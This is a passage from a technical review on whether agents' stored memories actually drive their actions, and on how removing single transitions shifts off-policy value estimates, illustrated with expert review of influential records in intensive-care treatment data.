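In the mountain car task, deleting every memory before the test run would almost certainly have changed nothing. The force on the car can be any number between −1 and 1, so the agent can't compare a few action values and take the highest. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020) therefore used two networks, an actor that sets the force and a critic that estimates how good each state is. The actor learns from those estimates during training. The map's values enter only on the critic's side, and the printed algorithm takes each action from the actor alone. With learning switched off, the critic no longer affects the actor.

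The 2022 paper does not name the version that drove the car. It says the agent uses the mixed value to select actions only when it has no separately learned policy. It also attributes differences between the car's test runs partly to random action selection, which fits an actor that samples its force from a probability distribution. A different design for the same task seems unlikely.

If the car did have an actor, its list contains the stored points nearest to the car's path, labelled with forces that the actor chose without using those points. The list therefore doesn't record memories that the agent used to choose actions. The memories did affect how the actor learned, but a test run can't show that effect. The new agents' success doesn't show whether the original agent used its memories to choose actions either, since a list of good states and actions helps a learner wherever the actions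 came from.

### A memory built afterwards

Some explanations use an episodic memory that was never part of the agent. In *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2023) trained a team of four units to fight four computer-controlled enemies in the strategy game StarCraft II. After training, they recorded 1,100 episodes and stored the action sequences in a neural memory that groups similar events.

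They then compressed the sequences. For one winning episode, the memory averaged the actions over intervals of three time steps. One algorithm merged the actions of the four units, and another merged repeated entries. This reduced 30 time steps to eight entries, in which the team moves west, splits north and south, moves west again, moves east, and then attacks enemies 0, 3, 1 and 2 in that order.

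The final strategy is much easier to read than 120 separate actions, but it leaves out some of the play. In steps 19 to 21, one unit was still attacking enemy 3 while the others attacked enemy 1, but the strategy lists only enemy 1. It also doesn't explain why the units started with enemy 0, which might have been the nearest or the weakest. Wai and colleagues leave such information about the state to future work. They suggest that another team could adopt the strategies and play about as well, but they don't report testing this.

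Erasing this memory would make no difference to how the team plays. Such summaries can still be useful if they match the agents' behaviour. Testing this one would mean counting how many of the 1,100 episodes follow the 0, 3, 1, 2 order and checking whether that order predicts new episodes. To test whether an agent acted because of a memory, someone would have to change the memory and check whether the action changes too.

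### Changing the memory to see whether the action changes

Researchers have begun to run this test on agents built from language models, which retrieve notes or records of past episodes and read them before acting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't necessarily use a record that appears in the text it reads. Retrieved text therefore can't be assumed to be the reason for the action.

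The agent in *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores tested corrections to earlier mistakes and retrieves one when the situation seems to match. Each retrieved record changed 0.29 actions on average, so at least 71% of them changed none. When the researchers shuffled the records among situations, each still changed 0.21 actions on average, and most of those changes were harmful, so a memory can alter an action without being relevant to it.

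How much a memory affects an agent also depends on the memory's form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with the memories of four kinds of agent. Emptying full records of past episodes, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, sharply lowered success on most tasks. Doing the same to short summaries of lessons learned usually had little effect. One agent that had only summaries did worse without them, but did about as well as before when meaningless symbols replaced their content. Quoting such a summary as the agent's reason for acting would be wrong, even if it sounded sensible. However, these experiments mostly measure success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent's actions change.

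*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a more targeted removal of memories. An agent in a simulated world had to build towers and had enough blocks for two. It had written in its memory files that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique, the average number of towers fell from six to two, while the agent's scores on three other goals stayed the same. This links the agent's notes on the technique to its ability to build more towers, but not to any single action.

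*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) provides the strictest test for single actions. A simulated robot picks up a block from one of several trays and later has to put it back. By then the trays look the same, so the robot needs its memory to know which one is correct. The researchers built 64 pairs of histories that ended in the same situation, and gave the robot the memory from each history in turn. Its movement changed in all 64 pairs. It headed for the correct tray 73% of the time, but it did so with both memories and in every repeat in only 20 pairs. The same robot had completed all 20 of its ordinary trial runs, so its success rate did not reveal the problem.

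In a second task, which involved swapping two blocks, exchanging the memories changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed the chosen tray. Whether the memory "changed the action" therefore depends on whether "action" means the exact motion or the choice of tray. A user who asks why the robot went to the left tray is asking about the choice.

Memory did steer the robot over longer stretches. Partway through ordinary runs of the first task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's history with one that pointed to another tray, and the robot went to that tray in all 48 continuations. On a physical robot, however, exchanging the memories moved the joints by about 0.008 radians on average, while the policy's own randomness moved them by about 0.067. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a single run whether the memory had made a difference.

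## How removing one transition changes an off-policy value estimate

Deleting a transition tests whether an estimate of a policy's value depends on it, much as erasing a memory can show whether an agent's action depended on that memory. How far the estimate moves depends on how the researcher computes it.

### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

Fitted Q-evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced as a simple new method, estimates the evaluation policy's Q-values by repeated regression:

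1. Start with any estimate of the Q-values, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded transition, compute a target. This is the reward plus the discounted Q-value, by the current estimate, of the action that the evaluation policy would take in the next state.
3. Fit a new Q-function that predicts these targets from the states and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Average the Q-values of the evaluation policy's actions over the starting states.

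For the robot with two doors and the policy "always go left", the first round gives a value of 1 for walking ahead in the corridor and 0 for the left door. The second round gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the left door, and later rounds change nothing. If step 2 used the action with the highest estimated value instead of the evaluation policy's action, this would be fitted Q-iteration, which learns a new policy. Each round uses the whole dataset at once, so if the regression has an exact solution, the order of the transitions doesn't matter. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) describes fitted Q-evaluation as the most popular method in practice, partly because neural networks are easy to train on squared errors.

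Importance sampling needs no Q-values. It is a weighted average of the returns (total discounted rewards) of whole trajectories, and each weight is a ratio of probabilities:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n g_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $g_n$ is the return of trajectory n, and $\pi_e$ and $\pi_b$ are the probabilities of the recorded action under the evaluation and behaviour policies. Suppose doctors, who represent the behaviour policy, choose a treatment half the time, and the evaluation policy always chooses it. Each step with that treatment doubles the trajectory's weight, so a trajectory of ten such steps has a weight of 1,024. A single step without the treatment reduces the weight to zero.

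The estimate is right on average, but it may depend on very few patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested learned treatment rules for sepsis on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight. Those patients had unusually short stays, of 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always picked the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

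A related measure is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of about 94 for 44,894 stroke patients (0.21%) and used fitted Q-evaluation instead.

### Defining influence

In their 2020 paper, Gottesman and colleagues apply the removal formula to a policy's estimated value and call the result the total influence of transition j:

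$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v$$

The individual influence $I_{i,j}$ is the same difference for one Q-value, that of the state and action where transition i starts:

$$I_{i,j} = \hat q_{-j}(s_i,a_i) - \hat q(s_i,a_i)$$

The total influence averages the individual influences over the starting transitions whose recorded action agrees with the evaluation policy. The normalised influence, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$, is the size of the change as a share of the original estimate. It can mislead when the estimate is close to zero, because even a tiny change can then produce a large ratio.

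Both definitions subtract the original estimate from the estimate without the transition, so a negative influence again means that the transition was raising the estimate. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, subtract in the opposite order, so the influence of the same removal would have the opposite sign.

### Averaging over neighbours

The easiest version of fitted Q-evaluation to understand estimates the Q-value of a state and action by averaging the targets of neighbouring transitions. A transition is a neighbour if it starts within a fixed distance of that state and uses the same action.

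Suppose a state and action have three neighbours with targets of 10, 2 and 0. Their average is 4. Without the 10, the average is 1, so that transition has an influence of −3. In general, removing a target $y_j$ from n targets with an average of $\bar y$ changes the average by

$$\frac{n\bar y - y_j}{n-1} - \bar y = \frac{\bar y - y_j}{n-1}$$

which here is (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

The removal also affects every earlier transition that leads to this region. Suppose an earlier transition earns no reward and ends in a state where the evaluation policy's action has these three neighbours. With a discount of 0.9, the removal lowers its target from 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a change of −2.7. If this transition is the only neighbour at a starting state, that state's value also falls by 2.7. If it is one of three neighbours and the other two lead elsewhere, the value falls by 0.9.

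Now suppose the dataset has two starting states, with estimated values of 3.6 and 5.4, and only the first leads to the region. The policy's estimated value is the average of the two, 4.5. The individual influences are −2.7 and 0, so the total influence is their average, −1.35, and the normalised influence is 30%.

A real dataset has many such routes, and Gottesman and colleagues use matrices to keep track of them. In row k of the matrix M, each neighbour of transition k's starting state and action has an entry of one divided by the number of neighbours, and every other entry is zero. The matrix M′ does the same for the state where transition k ends, paired with the evaluation policy's action there. If $\mathbf r$ is the list of all rewards, the Q-values are

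$$\hat{\mathbf q} = \mathbf\Phi\,\mathbf r, \qquad \mathbf\Phi = \mathbf M\left(\mathbf I + \gamma\mathbf M' + \gamma^2\mathbf M'^2 + \dots\right)$$

The entry $\Phi_{ik}$ is how much the Q-value at i would rise if the reward of transition k rose by 1. A change in the value of k's next state has the same effect as a change in k's reward, once multiplied by the discount. The individual influence of j on i is therefore

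$$I_{i,j} = \mathbb 1[j \text{ is a neighbour of } i]\,\frac{\hat q_i - y_j}{n_i - 1} + \gamma\sum_{k}\Phi_{ik}\,\frac{\hat q'_k - y_j}{n'_k - 1}$$

The sum runs over the transitions k that have j as a neighbour of their next state. The value of that next state is $\hat q'_k$, and $n_i$ and $n'_k$ are the numbers of neighbours of i and of k's next state. The first term is the effect of j as one of the targets averaged at i, and the second is its effect through earlier transitions.

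If j is the only neighbour of k's next state, removing it leaves no data there. The method then sets the value to zero, and the fraction in the sum becomes $-\hat q'_k$. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) Zero is an arbitrary choice. In the hospital data that Gottesman and colleagues use, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so deleting the only record of a treatment would give that treatment the best possible value.

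A larger problem with the formula, which Gottesman and colleagues describe as exact, is that the matrix Φ holds the routes as they were before the removal. This can cause a large error if a route passes through the removed transition's region twice, but makes no difference otherwise.

Suppose two patients are in the same condition and receive the same treatment. One recovers, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the record. The other stays in the same condition, with no reward. The estimated value v is the average of 10 and 0.9v, or about 9.1. Deleting the recovery leaves no reward in the data, so the value falls to zero, an influence of −9.1. The formula gives −1.7 instead, because Φ still has half the patients recovering at every step.

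Hospital patients often stay in much the same condition for hours, so loops like this seem likely unless the state includes the time. Rerunning the evaluation without the few highest-ranked transitions would give their true influence, but would miss any that the formula had ranked too low.

### Linear models

Fitted Q-evaluation can also use a linear model, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of D features, $\hat q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top \mathbf w$. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that this has a simple matrix form. Write $\psi_j$ for the features of transition j's state and action, and $\varphi_j$ for the features of its next state with the evaluation policy's action. If the repeated regression settles down, the weights are

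$$\mathbf w = \mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf b, \qquad \mathbf C = \sum_j \psi_j(\psi_j - \gamma\varphi_j)^\top, \qquad \mathbf b = \sum_j r_j\psi_j$$

Removing a transition takes one term out of each sum. The term that leaves C is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after such a change without a new inversion:

$$(\mathbf A + \mathbf u\mathbf v^\top)^{-1} = \mathbf A^{-1} - \frac{\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf u\mathbf v^\top\mathbf A^{-1}}{1 + \mathbf v^\top\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf u}$$

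Gottesman and colleagues apply it twice, once to remove $\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ and once for the part with the discount. Both parts begin with $\psi_j$, so one update is enough, and the result simplifies to

$$\mathbf w_{-j} - \mathbf w = -\frac{e_j}{1-h_j}\,\mathbf C^{-1}\psi_j$$

with $e_j = r_j + \gamma\varphi_j^\top\mathbf w - \psi_j^\top\mathbf w$ and $h_j = (\psi_j - \gamma\varphi_j)^\top\mathbf C^{-1}\psi_j$. Multiplying this change by the features of transition i gives the individual influence.

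The quantity $e_j$ is the temporal-difference error of the removed transition, the same error that Q-learning uses to update its estimates. A transition that the model fits perfectly therefore has no influence. The quantity $h_j$ measures how strongly the solution depends on the transition. If $h_j$ equals 1, the remaining data can't determine all the weights, and the formula divides by zero.

The earlier example is the special case with one feature that always equals 1 and three transitions that end their episodes with rewards of 10, 2 and 0. Then C is 3 and the weight is 4. For the transition with reward 10, the error is 6 and h is one third, so removing that transition changes the weight by −3, the same as the change in the average.

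With more features, removing a transition can change estimates far from its own region. In the neighbour method, the removal changes only nearby values and the values of states that lead to them. In a linear model, it changes the weights and so potentially every estimate, including those for patients who have little in common with the one whose transition was removed.

### Removing whole trajectories

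Importance sampling gives one weight to an entire trajectory, so the natural piece to remove is a trajectory. The estimate is an average of N products $w_n g_n$, and the averaging rule applies again:

$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_j g_j}{N-1}$$

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights, W, instead of by N. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate much less erratic. The influence becomes

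$$I_j = \frac{w_j(\hat v - g_j)}{W - w_j}$$

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 trajectories and only two match the evaluation policy. Each of those two has a weight of 1,024, as in the ten-step example above. One succeeded, with a return of 1, and the other failed, with a return of 0.

| | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1.024 | 0.5 |
| Influence of the success | −1.024 | −0.5 |
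| Influence of the failure | +0.001 | +0.5 |

The ordinary estimate is higher than any possible return. The failure hardly affects it, because a return of zero adds nothing to the sum, just like a trajectory that doesn't match the target policy at all. In the weighted estimate, the failure has half of the total weight.

Influence depends on both the dataset and the estimator. Gottesman and colleagues compared three importance-sampling estimators on the same simulated cancer patients, and the five most influential trajectories differed for each estimator.

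When importance weights are large, a value estimate can depend heavily on one patient. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a treatment policy on 500 patients. They capped each step's probability ratio at 20, but one trajectory still held two thirds of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 1.9. For that trajectory, $w_j/(W-w_j)$ is 2, so removing the patient would move a weighted importance-sampling estimate by twice the gap between the estimate and the patient's own outcome. Pei and colleagues' main estimator also uses fitted Q-evaluation, which can reduce this dependence.

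Both influence formulas hold the other trajectories' weights fixed. As Murphy notes, researchers who don't know the behaviour policy can estimate it from the dataset. Hospital studies have to do this because nobody can write down the exact probabilities behind a doctor's choices. Deleting a patient would then slightly change the estimated probabilities and therefore the other patients' weights, an effect the formulas leave out.

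### The cost of computing influence

Without these formulas, finding every influence would require repeating the evaluation once per transition. The table shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of transitions N, starting transitions S, rounds of fitting T and features D. For importance sampling, N is the number of trajectories, and their weights and returns are already stored.

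| Method | One evaluation | All influences by formula | One evaluation per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour averages | $N^2T$ | $NS$ | $N^3T$ |
| Linear model | $ND^2$ | at most $ND^3$ | $N^2D^2$ |
| Importance sampling | $N$ | $N$ | $N^2$ |

The hospital dataset had 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. With the neighbour formula, this requires computing at most about 2.4 million individual influences, each a short sum, instead of running the evaluation 6,863 times. For the linear model, the single update above uses only matrix-vector products, which reduces the computation for all influences to $ND^2$, about the same as for one evaluation.

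The figure for neighbour averages assumes that each influence takes constant time to compute. To guarantee this, Gottesman and colleagues suggest skipping any transition that neighbours the next states of very many other transitions. They argue that this can't miss anything important, because a transition's influence shrinks as that number grows.

A transition can have a large influence even when many routes lead to it. Suppose 100 recorded transitions lead to a state where the evaluation policy picks a treatment that doctors tried there only once. All 100 routes depend on that one record, and removing it could wipe out the entire estimate. With a normalised-influence threshold of 5% and an estimate close to the maximum possible value, the shortcut would skip every transition with 20 or more such routes, including this one. Having more alternatives to a record on each route reduces its influence,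 however many routes there are.

### What makes a transition influential

A transition affects the value estimate only if the evaluation policy could use it. In the neighbour method, transitions with different actions are never neighbours. If the policy would not take the recorded action, the transition therefore never enters an average that the policy's value depends on, and its influence is zero. Its influence is also zero if the policy never reaches that part of the state space.

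The transition must also be part of a sequence with an unusual return, and a very bad return can be as influential as a very good one. If the transition's target equals the average of its neighbours' targets, removing it doesn't change that average.

The last factor is the number of neighbours. In the first example, which had three neighbours, the target of 10 was 6 above the average and had an influence of −3. With 31 neighbours and the same average, its influence would be −0.2.

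Gottesman and colleagues illustrate these factors with an agent that moves across a plane. It starts at the origin and takes noisy steps of length 1 along a diagonal, and the reward for each step depends on its position. They left one region full of data and removed most of the transitions from two others, then repeated the experiment 200 times with new data. Influence was much higher in the sparse region that led to rewards than in the dense region. It was extremely low in the other sparse region, which led to no rewards.

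This demonstration supports the roles of returns and neighbours, but it can't test agreement with the evaluation policy because every transition in it has the same action. The low influence in the unrewarded region also depends on all the outcomes there being alike. If one path through that region had ended in a large penalty, the transitions on that path would have had more influence.

### Near-duplicates that hide each other

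Suppose the three neighbours have targets of 10, 10 and 0. Their average is about 6.7. Removing either 10 lowers it to 5, an influence of about −1.7, while removing both lowers it to 0. The joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects. The robot's three arrivals at the strong charger are the extreme case, since each has no influence by itself. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simple model of redundant data, in which every point has exactly zero influence.

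Statisticians call this masking, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces work on it back to at least 1980. It can occur in medical records when missing measurements are filled in. Gottesman and colleagues use the patient's most recent measurement, so a single faulty reading can appear in several consecutive transitions. If the patient's other measurements and treatment barely change, these transitions are neighbours, and removing any one of them may change the value estimate little because the others contain the same error. Removing all of a patient's transitions together would reveal such an error, but not one that several patients share.

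The influences of individual transitions can also add up to more than the effect of removing them all together. If five transitions form the only path to a reward, removing any one of them cuts the path, so each has the influence of the whole path. Gottesman and colleagues report that such sequences are common.

Testing every possible group would solve both problems, but it takes too long. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every set of 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. A single average needs no search, because removing the highest targets always lowers it most. The best set is harder to find in regression. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point isn't among the three that matter most together, so a search that starts with that point can never find the right set. *Most Influential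 Subset Selection* (2024) also shows that the joint effect of a group in linear regression can far exceed the sum of its members' separate effects. Linear fitted Q-evaluation has the same weakness, because it reduces to ordinary regression when every episode lasts one step.

Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the most influential set exactly, without testing every set, when the effect of a removal is a ratio of two sums. The algorithm works for some regression coefficients but doesn't directly apply to fitted Q-evaluation over several steps, where removing a transition also changes the targets of other transitions.

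### Why neural networks need a different approach

The averaging rule, the linear update and the importance-sampling formulas with fixed weights are exact. The neighbour formula is exact when no route returns to the removed transition's region. All of these work because the estimate is an average or the solution of a set of linear equations, so a researcher can write down the estimate for the smaller dataset directly.

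A neural network has no such solution. Its weights come from many small updates and depend on the random starting weights and the order of the data. In fitted Q-evaluation, each round also trains on targets produced by the previous round's network, so removing a transition changes the training data in every later round.

Influence functions, the usual substitute for retraining, use the slope and curvature of the training error at the final weights to estimate the effect of removing a transition. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that these estimates should agree well with retraining when the training error has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction, but often match it poorly for neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method assumes training has reached a true minimum,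 but real networks are rarely trained that far, and their training error is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

Even with retraining, the answer can vary, because two networks trained on identical data can produce different estimates. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this randomness obscured the effect of removing one example, and that the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. The correlation approached 90% only when the researchers averaged over hundreds of training runs. Pei and colleagues averaged three networks for each policy they evaluated, which is a reasonable way to steady a value estimate, but three networks are probably far too few to measure the influence of one transition.

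## Checking influential transitions with experts

Even with an exact formula for influence, someone has to decide what a large influence means. Gottesman and colleagues propose a procedure in which software selects a few transitions and a specialist, such as a senior clinician, judges them.

### From influence to verdict

For fitted Q-evaluation with neighbour averages, the procedure goes like this:

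1. Compute every transition's normalised influence and compare it with a threshold. Gottesman and colleagues use 5%.
2. If no transition exceeds the threshold, treat the estimate as reliable, as far as this check can tell.
3. If a transition exceeds it, look at the state it leads to. If the dataset has no similar state where someone took the evaluation policy's action, conclude that the data can't evaluate this policy.
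4. Otherwise, show the transition to an expert and ask whether it is representative, meaning that this action in this state would be likely to lead to this result.
5. If the expert accepts every flagged transition, keep the estimate. If not, discard the estimate, delete the suspect transition and repeat the evaluation, or limit the result to starting states that don't depend on it.

Step 3 needs no expert. Suppose the estimate depends on a patient whose blood pressure recovered after a high dose of a drug. The evaluation policy would now stop the drug, but no doctor in the dataset did so with a patient in this condition. Even if the record is accurate, the data don't show what would happen next. The dead end at least shows which data to collect. Transitions that end an episode also have no successor, so anyone applying the rule has to exempt them.

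Other estimators don't reveal dead ends in this way. A linear model gives a Q-value for any state and action, however far they are from the data. Importance sampling uses whole trajectories, so the expert has to judge a patient's entire course of treatment.

The question in step 4 is risky because an unlikely result can be real. Suppose a treatment kills one patient in 20, and the reward is −1 for death and 0 for survival. With one death among 20 similar patients, the estimate is −0.05. Deleting that death as unrepresentative would raise the estimate to 0 and make the treatment look safe. It would be better to ask whether the record is accurate, and then whether such results are about as common in the data as in practice.

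### One transition for a whole sequence

Experts have little time, so Gottesman and colleagues try to show them as few transitions as possible. When several transitions in a row form the only path to a large reward, each has the influence of the whole path, so the expert needs to see only one. If they reject it, deleting it also removes the effect of the others.

This shortcut is less safe when the expert accepts the transition, because the one shown may be fine while another contains a mistyped blood pressure. In their hospital study, Gottesman and colleagues reduced this risk by also showing the steps before and after each flagged transition.

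### Four simulated cancer datasets

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulator that describes a patient's tumour with four numbers and allows chemotherapy each month. The evaluation policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30. The simulated doctors follow this policy 70% of the time and choose at random otherwise. If the random choice is between treating and not treating, only about 0.8% of patients follow the policy for all 30 months, so the estimate has to combine pieces of many patients' records.

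| Dataset | Transitions above 5% | Verdict | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, predictable disease | none | reliable | under 1% |
| Less data, predictable disease | a sequence that leads to a dead end | can't evaluate | 38% |
| Somewhat random disease | several, all on the expected course | expert would accept | 8% |
| More random disease | several that start near the expected course and then leave it | expert would reject | 23% |

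The verdicts match the errors well, but no expert took part in this test. Gottesman and colleagues reasoned about what a clinician would conclude, and they knew the expected course from the simulator. They also showed only one dataset for each case. Running the procedure on hundreds of simulated datasets would have shown how often it leads to accepting a bad estimate or rejecting a good one.

The last dataset also shows the problem with "representative". The simulated disease does produce patients this extreme, so their records are not errors to correct. The expert would be right to distrust the estimate, but deleting those patients would hide how variable the disease is.

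With importance sampling, an expert who approves the five most influential patients has checked only the estimator that selected them. Gottesman and colleagues compared ordinary, weighted and per-decision versions, and each flagged different patients. The per-decision version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side because each has different weaknesses. Checking all four with experts would take four separate reviews.

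### Six transitions in intensive care

The main test used MIMIC-III, a public database of about 60,000 intensive-care admissions to one US hospital. Gottesman and colleagues selected 1,733 admissions of adults with repeated low blood pressure. They used 346 to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it.

Each state had 29 variables, including blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and earlier treatments. Doctors could give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), each at one of four levels including none, which makes 16 actions. The reward was 0 for a blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg and fell to −1 at 40 mmHg. If urine output was high enough, the reward stayed at 0 down to 55 mmHg. The evaluation policy chose the action doctors had taken most often in the 50 most similar states from the first group of patients.

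Six of the 6,863 transitions exceeded the 5% threshold. The researchers worked with an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, and they report the doctor's judgement on two of the six.

One of these transitions had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, but nobody gave any treatment. Blood pressure was otherwise stable, the patient was awake and alert, and urine output was normal. The intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. The researchers replaced the reading with the patient's most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and repeated the evaluation, and the transition's influence fell below the threshold.

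In the other case, the patient's level of consciousness dropped suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment started only at the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this transition's influence also fell below the threshold.

The remaining four transitions, two of them from the same patient, appear in an appendix without a verdict.

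### Whether the corrections improved the estimate

The procedure made good use of the intensivist's time, since reviewing a handful of transitions was enough to find a doubtful reading that could change the estimate by 29%. But the test covered only one dataset and one policy, and the intensivist was part of the research team.

The fall in influence doesn't confirm that the corrections were right. A transition is influential partly because few others resemble it. Normal blood pressure without treatment is far more common than very low blood pressure without treatment, so changing the reading to 80 gave the transition many more neighbours. That would lower its influence even if the original reading was true. The same goes for the moved treatments. Delays happen in hospitals, and one step in this dataset can last up to four hours. If the delay was real, the researchers replaced a record of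 late treatment with one of prompt treatment.

No outcome data showed that the corrected estimate was closer to the policy's true value. As a rough check, the researchers could have compared the estimates before and after correction with an estimate from 1,041 admissions in the same cohort, which they had left unused to save computation.

It would also have helped to give the intensivist a mix of flagged and random transitions without saying which were which. An expert who knows that a record was flagged may find a reason to reject it. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, warn that experts' qualitative checks of a policy's recommendations are hard to standardise and may suffer from confirmation bias.

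Correcting only the most influential records can make an estimate worse. Suppose one faulty record raises an estimate by 10%, while 20 others each lower it by 0.5%. The errors cancel, so the estimate is correct. A 5% threshold flags only the first record, and correcting it leaves the estimate 10% too low.

A rule that applies to every patient would avoid this. In the hospital data, the state holds the lowest blood pressure since the last decision, so a single false reading can make a stable patient look dangerously ill. The flagged transition would be a clue to this general fault, and requiring two low readings in a row would fix it in every record, including those whose influence is below 5%.

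The choice of policy also made the test easier. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that offline evaluation is reliable only when the evaluation policy stays close to the behaviour policy. A policy that follows common practice is close by design. A more unusual policy would depend on fewer records and probably lead to more dead ends.

### Faults spread over many records

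*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and those patients die more often even with treatment. If the dataset doesn't record how sick each patient was, never treating anyone looks like a good policy. In a large dataset such as this, removing any one patient hardly changes the estimate, so it would pass step 2 of the procedure as reliable. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can fail in many ways that their method doesn't test.

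Rhee describes a less obvious form of confounding in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The reward included information about how severe each patient's condition was initially, which can make a policy seem better than the physicians' decisions. The E-value, a common measure of sensitivity to hidden factors, doesn't cover this because it applies only to factors missing from the data.

For such reasons, Gottesman and colleagues say that expert review complements error bounds but does not replace them. An error bound describes the uncertainty that remains if certain assumptions hold, such as the absence of hidden confounding. The data alone usually can't confirm those assumptions, but an expert may notice when one is false. Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses human knowledge to make cautious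 estimates less pessimistic.

Ji and colleagues developed a method for finding systematic faults. They used 20,090 intensive-care admissions to reproduce a published study of sepsis treatment, in which an agent had learned a model of how patients respond and a policy based on that model. They selected cases where the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted surprisingly good results. For each case, they used the model to simulate what would happen, then compared the simulation with the patient's medical notes.

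One patient with advanced lung cancer died, but in all five simulations the model predicted that the patient would survive for at least 90 days with little more than a change in fluids and vasopressors. Some simulated stays ended within four hours, and simulated patients often left intensive care while still on vasopressors.

Ji and colleagues then checked the whole dataset. Of the simulated stays that ended in survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. Much of the problem came from how the original study had prepared its data, cutting every stay off after 20 steps and attaching the patient's eventual survival or death to the last step. The model therefore learned that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment. No single transition caused this, so removing transitions one at a time would not have revealed it.

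The sepsis study also shows that influence can mislead when data are scarce. For patients in one condition, the policy recommended a large dose that only six recorded patients had received, all of whom survived. With the most common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. If only survival counts, none of the six records has any influence, because deleting one leaves the survival rate at 100%. But six survivors are weak evidence for the larger dose, since at the common treatment's survival rate of 92%, six patients would all survive about 60% of the time. Showing the number of similar records next to each influence would make this problem easy to see.

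### Asking experts about treatments nobody gave

The evaluation can continue past a dead end if an expert can estimate what would have happened there. Tang and Wiens ask experts for these estimates, called counterfactual annotations, for treatments that a patient could have received but did not.

Adding the annotations directly to the data can distort it. In an example from Tang and Wiens, there are two equally common kinds of patient. Whatever the treatment, the first kind has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. The dataset has one patient of each kind. If an expert correctly adds that the first patient would also have earned 1 with another treatment, the dataset seems to contain two patients of the first kind and one of the second, and the estimated value rises to 2/3. Tang and Wiens solve this by making each patient's record and annotations share a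 total weight of 1. They tested the method only with simulated annotations.

If the annotations are wrong, using them can be worse than using none. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, therefore use them only to train a model that predicts rewards, and then correct the model's errors with the recorded outcomes. They prove that the resulting estimate is right on average even with biased annotations, provided that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and that it sometimes takes every action the evaluation policy might take. The second condition fails at a dead end, where there are no recorded outcomes to correct a mistaken expert, so the estimate there depends on the accuracy of the expert's annotation.

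Mandyam and colleagues tested this on potassium treatment, using MIMIC-IV, a database with records of more than 65,000 patients. They used doses given to patients without kidney disease to estimate the value of the doses given to patients with it. With 100 annotations, their estimator had the lowest error of those they compared. They measured the error against observed outcomes, which the 2020 study of low blood pressure did not do.

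However, the annotations came from OpenAI's o1 language model, not clinicians. Each decision was a single step, and a linear model predicted its result. *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) also used language-model annotations for single-step medical decisions. The annotations improved most estimates, but only up to a point, and the paper offers a way to tell when adding more stops helping.

### Neural estimators and larger datasets

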